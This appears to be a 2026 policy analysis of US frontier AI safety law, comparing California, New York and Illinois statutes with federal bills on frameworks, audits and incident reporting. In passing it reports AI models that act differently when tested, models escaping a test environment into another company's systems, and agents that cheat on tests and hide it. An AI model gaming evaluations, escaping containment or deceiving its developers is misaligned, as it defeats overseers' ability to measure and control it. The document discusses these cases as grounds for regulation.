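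A model that refuses to discuss pathogens mainly when it is being tested would satisfy an outcome rule and still help an attacker. The closest precedent is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars carried software that recognized official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites that scandal as an example of companies gaming a rule. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but a language model could learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone at the company intending it. An investigator looking for deliberate fraud would then find none.

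Tests can still be useful to the law. If a model gives detailed, accurate help during a test, it is at least capable of giving that help. OpenAI's legal framework therefore treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A law could forbid a model's release after a bad result without treating a good result as proof of safety.

A law could also regulate how companies test, which is easier to verify than how dangerous a model is. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* criticizes earlier assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic for lacking control groups, random assignment or thresholds set in advance. An official could check for all three without expertise in virology.

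Even better testing will leave doubt about whether a model is dangerous, so a law has to specify who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity although it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Under an outcome rule that requires the state to prove danger, a less careful company could have released the same model without safeguards and probably won in court.

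### Duty of care

Under a duty of care, a court or regulator judges a developer by what a reasonable developer would have done about a foreseeable danger, rather than by a fixed limit. American courts have applied this standard to railways, drugs and cars. It does not require a list of approved tests.

In 1947, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose a proper laboratory trial costs $20 million and would lower the chance of an attack causing $50 billion in damage by one in a thousand. The expected saving is $50 million, so a reasonable developer runs the trial. If the trial would lower the chance by only one in ten thousand, the expected saving is $5 million and the developer may skip it. Nobody knows which figure is closer for biological weapons,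 so the difficulty of measuring the risk also makes the duty hard to apply, although a court can weigh all the evidence instead of relying on one score.

A developer can't escape the duty by pointing out that its competitors are equally careless. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Hand's court found the tugs unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, even though most of the industry did without them. The duty therefore has an advantage over a duty to follow one's own framework, which a company can limit by setting itself a low standard.

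The duty is harder to enforce after an attack. Victims suing for damages would have to show that the developer's failure contributed to the attack, though the attacker might have used several models and many textbooks. The developer would also argue that the attacker's crime was the true cause, but that argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable. A statute could avoid much of this difficulty by letting a regulator enforce the duty before anyone is hurt. California's 2025 act does not do this. The legislature wrote in the act's findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care," but the act does not require due care.

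A company could also try to avoid learning about a danger by not running tests that might reveal it. The law limits this tactic by holding the developer to what it should have known. But a large file of favorable opinions may still persuade a judge who can't assess the biology.

### Prior approval

Under a prior approval rule, a developer can't release a model until it convinces officials that the model is safe enough. To prove a violation, the enforcer only has to show that the developer released the model without permission. The United States already regulates nuclear power plants this way.

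Approval before training is harder to design than approval before release because no model exists yet to test, and Schuett and colleagues note that capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training. Officials would have to judge the planned computing power, the company's security and the results from earlier models. But requiring approval only before release would miss dangers inside the company. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

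An approval can also become outdated. Officials might approve a model with little practical ability in biology, and the developer might later connect it to laboratory software or train it further. A license would need to specify which changes require a new application.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argued that the Trump administration had already created a licensing scheme in practice by restricting Anthropic's models in June and asking OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. The comparison fairly describes the effect on those two companies. But a true licensing law would publish its criteria, and a developer that met them could expect permission.

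### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish between *rules*, which specify conduct in advance, and *standards*, which state an aim and leave the details for later. Schuett and colleagues, who call standards "principles," use driving as their example. A 70-mile-an-hour limit is a rule, and a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Drivers know exactly what the limit allows and the police can enforce it easily, but 70 may be far too fast in fog.

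AI changes so quickly that specific rules can soon become outdated. A rule written in 2023 around the quick biology tests of the time would be nearly useless now that Anthropic's models pass most of them. A broader standard, such as "adequate safeguards against biological misuse," would still apply, but companies would have to guess what was adequate and might spend too much or too little, depending on how cautious they were.

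The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules make most sense for frequent, repetitive conduct. Frontier AI involves a handful of developers and a few dozen important releases a year, which favors standards. However, courts usually clarify a standard by deciding many cases, and waiting for many cases about biological attacks would be unacceptable, so someone other than the courts would have to supply the detail.

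Legislators can divide the work of defining a duty among several levels of rules. A statute might require adequate protection against biological misuse, an agency rule might require a controlled trial before release, and a technical standard might set the number of participants in the trial and how it is scored.

Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments start mostly with broad principles, supervise companies closely and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. They assumed that developers knew more than regulators about how to make models safe but did not fully share the public's interest in doing so. Both assumptions look sound after the events of 2026. Close supervision is essential to their plan because, without it, each developer decides for itself whether it has complied with a broad principle.

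Monitoring and security practices may already be mature enough for precise rules. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as break-ins and to strengthen security throughout development.

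## What do state laws already require?

The three state laws mainly require disclosure and oblige large developers to follow the frameworks they write. California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Two years later, he asked for parts of it to be revived.

### SB 1047 and the veto

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

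Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and include a way to shut it down. From 2026, the developer would have needed an outside audit every year. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. In the California Legislature's versions of the bill, a board would have had to approve new regulations before they took effect.

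OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had won several amendments, concluded that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks. The opponents' best argument was that developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, might have been held responsible for what others did with modified copies that the developers could no longer control.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to regulating models based on their size. He wrote that a small, specialized model could be as dangerous as a huge one, so the law might give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill's requirements didn't depend on how people used a model, so strict rules would have applied to a large model even for trivial tasks.

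SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047, kept that bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, although size is a crude measure of danger. The big change was in what developers above the threshold had to do. SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of an unreasonably risky model, and it doesn't require an audit or a shutdown mechanism.

An expert report helped shape the narrower law. After the veto, Newsom asked AI experts for a framework that would balance safety with innovation, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* (2025). KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) listed four requests to lawmakers in the group's March draft:

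- require companies to disclose risks and vulnerabilities;
- establish an independent third party to evaluate models;
- protect whistleblowers;
- assess the need for a system to inform the government about harmful models.

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published the final version of its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 adopted key elements of the report. The law requires disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but not independent evaluation. A large developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but it can lawfully report that none did. The California State Assembly analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor."

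### California's SB 53

The central requirement of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is that large frontier developers write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests its models, secures their weights, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a company that doesn't use outside assessors could apparently say so and comply.

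Large developers must review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't forbid changes that weaken a framework. Even if Anthropic had put its promise to pause in its legal framework, it could have deleted the promise in February 2026 as long as it published its reasons.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. Much of this is basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with a new model.

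Developers must produce a transparency report only when they make a model available to others, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need one. Instead, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Quarterly summaries are too infrequent to warn anyone about a fast-moving breach like the one at Hugging Face.

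A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

These deadlines achieve less than they could because few events count as incidents. SB 53 counts theft and loss of control only if someone is hurt. SB 1047 would have required developers to report stolen weights, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they can reveal a fault before a plane crashes, but SB 53 largely gives up that early warning.

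The public has no right to see the reports, although officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that doesn't name the companies. If Brookings is right that the law covers only five to eight companies, readers may be able to guess some of the names.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

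Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who files a report a monthly update and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses.

The new protections may not cover an engineer who trains models but has no safety role, though California's general whistleblower law still covers employees who report violations. Even so, the whistleblower rules may be the best check on the rest of the act, because employees can see whether the company ran the tests it described, which outsiders usually can't.

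### What developers have published under SB 53

Companies have responded to SB 53 with documents of uneven quality, from the separate legal frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI to xAI's minimal one. The Future of Life Institute's July grades covered each company's safety practices as a whole, so they don't measure the quality of these documents.

The act doesn't require any official to review each framework and decide whether its safeguards are adequate, though the attorney general can sue over a missing or noncompliant one. In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the California legislature's nonpartisan adviser, described the existing requirements as focused largely on public reporting.

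The first official reports under SB 53 are due around January 1, 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will report on incidents, the attorney general will report on disclosures by employees, and the Department of Technology will recommend whether to update the law's definitions. None of the three offices has to assess the frameworks.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature also began with a stricter bill. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. The June version also required annual safety reviews, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

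Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers agree to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's SB 53 and does not limit deployment. It also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators in both states had passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but each state's governor kept it from taking effect.

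The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), is still somewhat stronger than California's. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the same ten topics, which would give the state a better case against a vague framework than California's "approaches" does. The developer also needs the state's agreement to set its schedule for summaries of internal risks.

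New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. That period starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the report until it finishes a long investigation. New York copied California's definition of an incident, so its law covers the same few events.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the state's costs. They can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current statement. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, while a publicly traded one only has to list owners of at least 50 percent. The filing requirement resembles a license, but the state doesn't judge whether a model is safe before accepting the statement.

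The Department of Financial Services can use its rulemaking power to require more information, such as what a developer learned after an incident. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the March amendments, introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026). The bill, which has not become law, would go further by setting minimum standards for large developers' frameworks.

### Illinois's SB 315

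Illinois passed its law with little opposition. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, the House approved it unanimously, and five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mainly adds a yearly compliance audit, beginning in 2028. A large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has substantially complied with the act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. Within 30 days of receiving the results, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. This should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. But Illinois, like California, requires developers only to describe how they "approach" each topic, so Gallagher's warning about audits against weak frameworks applies.

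The act adopts New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which go to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Large developers must file an ownership statement every year instead of every two years. They must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier for researchers to compare companies.

The version of the Illinois bill that passed the state Senate keeps much of the whistleblower protection that New York dropped. It includes California's anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and ban on retaliation, but not California's rule that a company must prove it had another reason for punishing an employee.

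All three states let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state one if state officials have designated the federal standard equivalent or stricter. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reporting. In Illinois, a developer could satisfy the whole act this way, but only if the federal standard also required independent audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
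|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Duties of every frontier developer | Transparency reports, incident reports, no retaliation against whistleblowers | Transparency reports, incident reports | Transparency reports, incident reports, no retaliation against whistleblowers |
| Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework, summaries of internal risks, anonymous staff channel | Framework, summaries of internal risks, ownership statement, share of state costs | Framework and yearly audit (both from 2028), summaries of internal risks, anonymous staff channel, ownership statement, fee |
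| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

### What no state requires

The three laws share their definitions and the ten topics, so a developer can write one framework for all of them. The laws also have the same gaps.

No state prescribes a particular test or sets a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. Suppose a large developer's tests show that a new model can break into most corporate networks without human help. Once all three laws are fully in force, the developer's framework will have to describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what it does when a model crosses one. The framework might say only that senior executives will weigh the risks against the benefits. If the executives then decide to release the model, the company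 must summarize its assessment in the transparency report but doesn't need anyone's permission.

Now suppose the company keeps the model for its own engineers, and the model escapes and copies another firm's customer records. If nobody is hurt, the damage stays below $1 billion and the model's behavior doesn't meet the narrow test for deception, the states might learn of the escape only if the company or the victim chooses to tell them.

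Legislators' focus on disclosure in 2025 was defensible. Nobody could measure danger well enough to set a good numerical limit, and consistent reports from developers would help the state write better rules later. This reasoning supports SB 53's modest framework duty much better than its narrow definition of an incident. A legislature that wants evidence before it regulates further should want reports of stolen weights and escaped models even when nobody is hurt.

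### California's plans for 2027

On September 18, 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by mid-November (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He asked them how to require outside safety evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of safety frameworks. He also wanted developers to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents," including breaches like those in July. In the same order, he revived the idea of a shutdown mechanism from SB 1047 and told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, two new laws on independent verifiers and auditors.

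The agencies' 85-page report came out on November 18. Its main recommendation is that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would also have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The report calls for wider incident reporting and for powers to shut models down and limit recursive self-improvement.

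These proposals address the main weaknesses of SB 53. State standards would stop a developer from satisfying the law with a framework that commits it to almost nothing, and checks during development could cover a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. The governor's office also says the standards would apply to "all AI companies," which, taken literally, would include far more than the few developers SB 53 covers. That would answer Newsom's old objection to regulating by size, but it would also bring in many small companies whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

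Newsom leaves office in January, so the outcome depends largely on his successor, Xavier Becerra, and the new legislature. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported in September that neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm policies on AI safety.

By November, Governor-elect Becerra had promised to move quickly on legislation in January. He argued that AI companies should not judge their own safety, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). He called the recommendations a starting point and said he wanted the law to cover standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority. He has not committed to the report's specific proposals.

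On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week to "fast-track" the administrative work for laws he expects to pass within months, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026). As of December 5, he had not issued it. The order could prepare agencies to carry out the new laws, but it could not impose those laws' duties on developers.

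Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report but did not name the lawmakers. Wolffe points to two senators with related proposals: Josh Becker, who has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Jerry McNerney, who has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

Newsom would like the legislature to pass the bills in a special session, but its new members don't take office until December 7, so Becerra is more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call one. Developers could have to comply with a law from a special session within months. Ordinary California laws generally take effect on January 1 of the year after they pass, which would mean 2028 for a bill passed next spring.

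## What would the federal proposals require?

Congress has more AI bills than it could realistically debate. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens across both chambers in mid-September, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed of those aimed at catastrophic risk, and Representative Trahan has already announced a third version. A rival House outline and a Senate draft are at earlier stages, and none of these proposals is law.

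The House bill starts from the safety frameworks that companies already write, while an older Senate bill would have the government test the models itself. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Senate bill in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025), the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program that tests the most powerful systems for dangerous behavior, and companies that don't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The text in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes the program's purpose as giving Congress test data on which to base later regulation.

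### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan's first version, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, went far beyond frontier safety. More than thirty of its sections dealt with the workforce, cybersecurity and research. One of these would have required employers to say in a mass-layoff notice whether AI was a substantial factor in the layoffs.

The draft's frontier provisions resembled California's law. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a safety framework, and developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft went beyond California's law in two ways. It would have required large developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by government, to judge whether their frameworks were adequate. It would also have barred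 AI companies from punishing employees or contractors for reporting violations of federal AI law, and allowed workers who suffered retaliation to recover twice their lost pay.

In exchange, the draft would have displaced state laws on model development for three years. Bullock, writing for the research institute LawAI, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but thought it would probably face opposition. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, strongly opposed it, saying in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it gave up state protections for children and consumers "for nothing in return." That criticism understates what the draft offered, which included mandatory frameworks and outside assessment.

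Trahan told reporters on June 9 that the draft was open to changes and that Congress needed to act this year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

### What changed in July

The version introduced in July has nine sections, all about frontier AI. It also regulates more strictly than the June draft in several respects:

- A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set binding minimum requirements for frameworks. The June draft had given CAISI the job of writing voluntary guidelines.
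- Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, the same deadline as in New York and Illinois.
- Large developers would have to register with the government before they could develop or operate a frontier model.
- The Secretary of Commerce could temporarily suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The sponsors also replaced the single revenue threshold with three tiers. Only the biggest companies would need an IVO to judge the quality of their safeguards, while companies in the middle tier would need a simpler check on whether they followed their own frameworks.

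Trahan credited critics of the draft for many of the improvements. In a release carried by Capitol Releases, she said that the consumer group Public Knowledge had offered "rigorous, good-faith feedback" and that the sponsors had worked to address its concerns. The bill now displaces a narrower range of state law, but that displacement no longer has a three-year limit. Obernolte's office said he aimed to concentrate oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models, which fits the new tiers.

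The July bill dropped the whistleblower protections. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that employees would have no route for reporting violations. Obernolte had backed a separate whistleblower bill in 2025 and may have preferred to pass those protections on their own. But if only the FRONTIER Act passed, the gap would be serious, because many violations would be visible only from inside the company. For example, an auditor who visits once a year may not learn that engineers switched off monitoring for a week.

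### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI development spending. Both totals cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies. Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports |
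| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; summaries of risk from internal use; registration and a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an IVO, with a report at least every six months |

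Three invented companies show how the tiers would work. Each has trained a model above the computing threshold, and the figures are three-year totals.

**Alder** has $30 million in revenue, which puts it in the lowest tier whatever it spends, because a developer must meet both financial tests to move up. When it releases a model, it must publish basic information such as the intended uses, the restrictions on use and how far outsiders took part in testing. It must report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If someone's life is in imminent danger, it must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident.

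Alder doesn't have to write a safety framework. Its transparency report must include risk assessments carried out under its framework, so without a framework, it may have no assessments to report. If it never releases the model, it doesn't need a transparency report either.

This seems too lenient for some companies. Suppose Alder raises $8 billion from investors and spends it training a model as capable as any in the world. Until it sells something, Alder has the same duties as a small company that has barely crossed the computing threshold. Once its revenue passes $50 million, Alder has 90 days to publish a framework, but it might do its most dangerous work before then.

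Birch has $400 million in revenue and has spent $1.5 billion on AI development, so it would count as a large developer. It would have to publish a framework, follow it and pay an outside auditor to check its compliance every year. If the framework promised outside testing before each release and Birch skipped it once, Birch would be breaking federal law, and the auditor should record the lapse. Birch would also have to send a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepts.

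To register, Birch must name its contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who has owned 5 percent or more of the company in the past five years. Because Birch's revenue is below $500 million, the three current state laws would be more lenient and would not require it to write a framework.

**Cedar** has $20 billion in revenue and spends $15 billion on AI development, so it is a very large developer. It has all of Birch's duties and must also hire an IVO. Suppose Cedar promises in its framework to run one easy biology test before each release, and does so every time. The auditor should find that Cedar complied, but the IVO should find that the test was inadequate and recommend a better one.

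Frameworks, audits and registration would become mandatory no sooner than a year after enactment. Cedar's IVO assessments would be due a year after the government licensed the first suitable IVO, and officials would have up to 180 days just to write the licensing rules. If they took all 180 days, Cedar could wait about eighteen months before hiring an IVO.

The Under Secretary could raise any of the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, which would make it hard to match them to the companies that pose catastrophic risk, as the bill requires. Raising the thresholds makes sense as more companies cross 10^26 operations without building anything unusually dangerous. But better algorithms also let developers get the same capability from less computing. If a dangerous model someday needs only 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

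### What a framework would have to contain

The bill lists nine topics that frameworks must cover, most of which also appear in the state laws. A developer must include information on how it identifies thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models against them, uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally, and protects model weights. Like California's term "approaches," this wording requires a description, so on its own it would allow a weak framework.

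The Under Secretary's rules therefore matter much more than the list. They could require every threshold to be measurable, so that a company could no longer rely on a promise to exercise judgment. It is less clear that the rules could set the thresholds themselves. The bill refers to the thresholds "utilized by such developer," and Trahan's summary of the July bill describes the rulemaking power as narrow. A company facing a federal limit on how much help a model may give with biological weapons could argue in court that Congress left that choice to developers. If Congress wants the Under Secretary to set such limits, saying so in the bill would be safer.

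Developers could still revise their frameworks. As in California, they would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. They could not cut an element required by the federal minimum, but they could abandon any promise that went beyond it.

The ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It applies only to transparency reports and only to statements that a developer knows are inaccurate. It wouldn't cover a company that lied in its published framework about the tests it runs, although the lie could be caught in other ways, such as by an auditor finding that the company hadn't followed the framework.

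The bill handles restricted releases sensibly. If a developer gave a model to selected customers under confidentiality rules for security reasons, it could delay its public report as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary first. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos might have qualified. The bill also treats publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification, so a company that made a closed model downloadable would have to publish a new report.

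### How much risk is acceptable?

The IVO's assessment needs a standard, and the bill supplies one. A developer's safeguards must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. In rough mathematical terms, a model passes if

*B* > *P* × *L*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *P* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause.

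Suppose a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in losses. A model expected to bring $200 billion in benefits could pass with a probability of catastrophe just under 2 percent, while a model expected to bring $2 billion would fail at anything above 0.02 percent. The standard allows the more valuable model to be up to a hundred times as dangerous. Drug regulators make a similar comparison when they accept severe side effects from a drug that treats cancer but not from one that treats headaches. Unlike patients, who can decline a drug, the victims of an engineered pandemic would have had no say in the model's release.

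The formula resembles Judge Hand's test for negligence, but Hand weighed the cost of one more precaution against the harm it would prevent, while the bill weighs a model's benefits against its expected losses. Suppose the $200 billion model has a 1 percent chance of causing the catastrophe, and a $1 million filter would halve that chance. The filter would reduce expected losses by $50 billion, so a developer that left it out would plainly be negligent under Hand's test. Under the bill's definition, the model passes without the filter because its benefits exceed its expected losses of $100 billion.

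An IVO could still recommend the filter, and minimum requirements might cover it. Congress could fix the definition more directly by also requiring any precaution that clearly costs less than the harm it would prevent. Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, so the numbers would often be guesses under either test. But judging whether a particular filter is worth installing is easier than adding up everything good and bad that a model might do.

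### Catastrophes and incidents

The July bill's definition of catastrophic risk keeps the state laws' thresholds (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage) but changes one of the three ways a model can contribute. State laws refer to expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill adds cyber weapons and drops the expert-level requirement, so any assistance that isn't publicly available could count.

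That is probably an improvement. A model that corrects a beginner's mistakes may help an attack succeed more than one that recites advanced theory, and nobody can look up advice tailored to one person's failed experiment. Property damage can also include damage to intangible property, such as data, but not a fall in a company's share price.

Developers would have to report the same four kinds of critical safety incident that state laws cover: theft of or tampering with model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception of the developer. Unlike under the state laws, they would have to report theft and loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

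The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted as loss of control, because OpenAI's models left their test environment and entered another company's systems. But the bill doesn't define the term. OpenAI had told the models to hack, so a company in its position could argue that they went too far with an assigned task and hacked the wrong systems, but never escaped its control. That argument is weak, but a company with 72 hours to decide whether to report an embarrassing event might be tempted to use it.

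*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests to the bill. Such rules might prevent a model from escaping, whereas incident reports would only inform the government of an escape.

### The November revisions

Trahan used the July breaches to press for a vote. WestfordCAT's *Trahan urges Congress to approve the FRONTIER Act after AI security breaches* (2026) quotes a July 30 statement that AI models had broken into real companies for the second time that month. According to a summary published on November 19, the updated bill would widen the reporting rules in ways that fit those events, covering near misses, models that deceive their developers and incidents that affect critical infrastructure. It would also add corrective orders, which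 are official instructions to fix a specific safety failing.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Suppose a model finds a way out of its test environment and an engineer happens to notice before it reaches the internet. Under the July text, the developer could claim that it never lost control of the model. If near misses count, the incident could be reportable even if that claim is true. Near misses are hard to define because models routinely try disallowed actions during security tests, and a rule that covered every attempt would overwhelm officials with reports. A workable definition might cover cases in which a safeguard failed and only luck, or the last remaining safeguard, prevented harm.

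The July version covered deception only where it showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Agents that cheat on a test and then hide it, as Painter described at the September hearing, might not meet that condition, because it is hard to prove that a particular lie made a catastrophe more likely. The revision will make the most difference on deception if its full text drops or loosens the condition.

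The infrastructure category would help with deliberate misuse. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital's computers for a day, causing $20 million in damage but no deaths, the July bill might not require a report, because the developer hasn't lost control of the model in the usual sense and the damage is far below $1 billion. An infrastructure category should cover the attack if the developer knows about it, but companies often learn only later, if at all, what a customer did with their model.

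With a corrective order, the government could tell a company to fix a weakness, such as a badly secured test environment, while the company continues its other work. Under the July bill, the attorney general could sue a developer for violating its duties, and the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Both measures are much more severe than a corrective order, and neither suits a case like this, because a lawsuit takes too long and the danger may not be imminent.

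Trahan promised to release the full text later, and the proposal's force will depend heavily on its details. For example, a corrective order would have little more force than a recommendation if a company could ignore it while appealing.

### The SAFE AI Act outline

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the act would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent. An outsider would check the developers' work, the government could impose civil penalties, and officials would have emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

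This is close to the FRONTIER Act. The clearest disagreement is over state powers. Jacobs, a California Democrat, described the proposal as a floor that states could build on. Maloy, a Utah Republican, also wants to let Utah and other states set their own safeguards. The White House has asked Congress to do the opposite, but Maloy's support suggests that keeping state powers isn't only a Democratic cause.

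The sponsors also want the rules to change with the technology. That could solve a problem created by the FRONTIER Act's one-way thresholds, but the law would have to give somebody the power to change the rules, and the limits of that power will be contentious. The sponsors can leave such questions open more easily in an outline than in a bill, but developers can't use the outline to plan their compliance until the sponsors settle the wording.

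The two House proposals have so much in common that their sponsors could probably combine the safety duties fairly easily. For example, a merged bill could use the FRONTIER Act's tiers and the November reporting rules. The sponsors would find it much harder to agree on what happens to SB 53 and similar laws.

### The Senate draft

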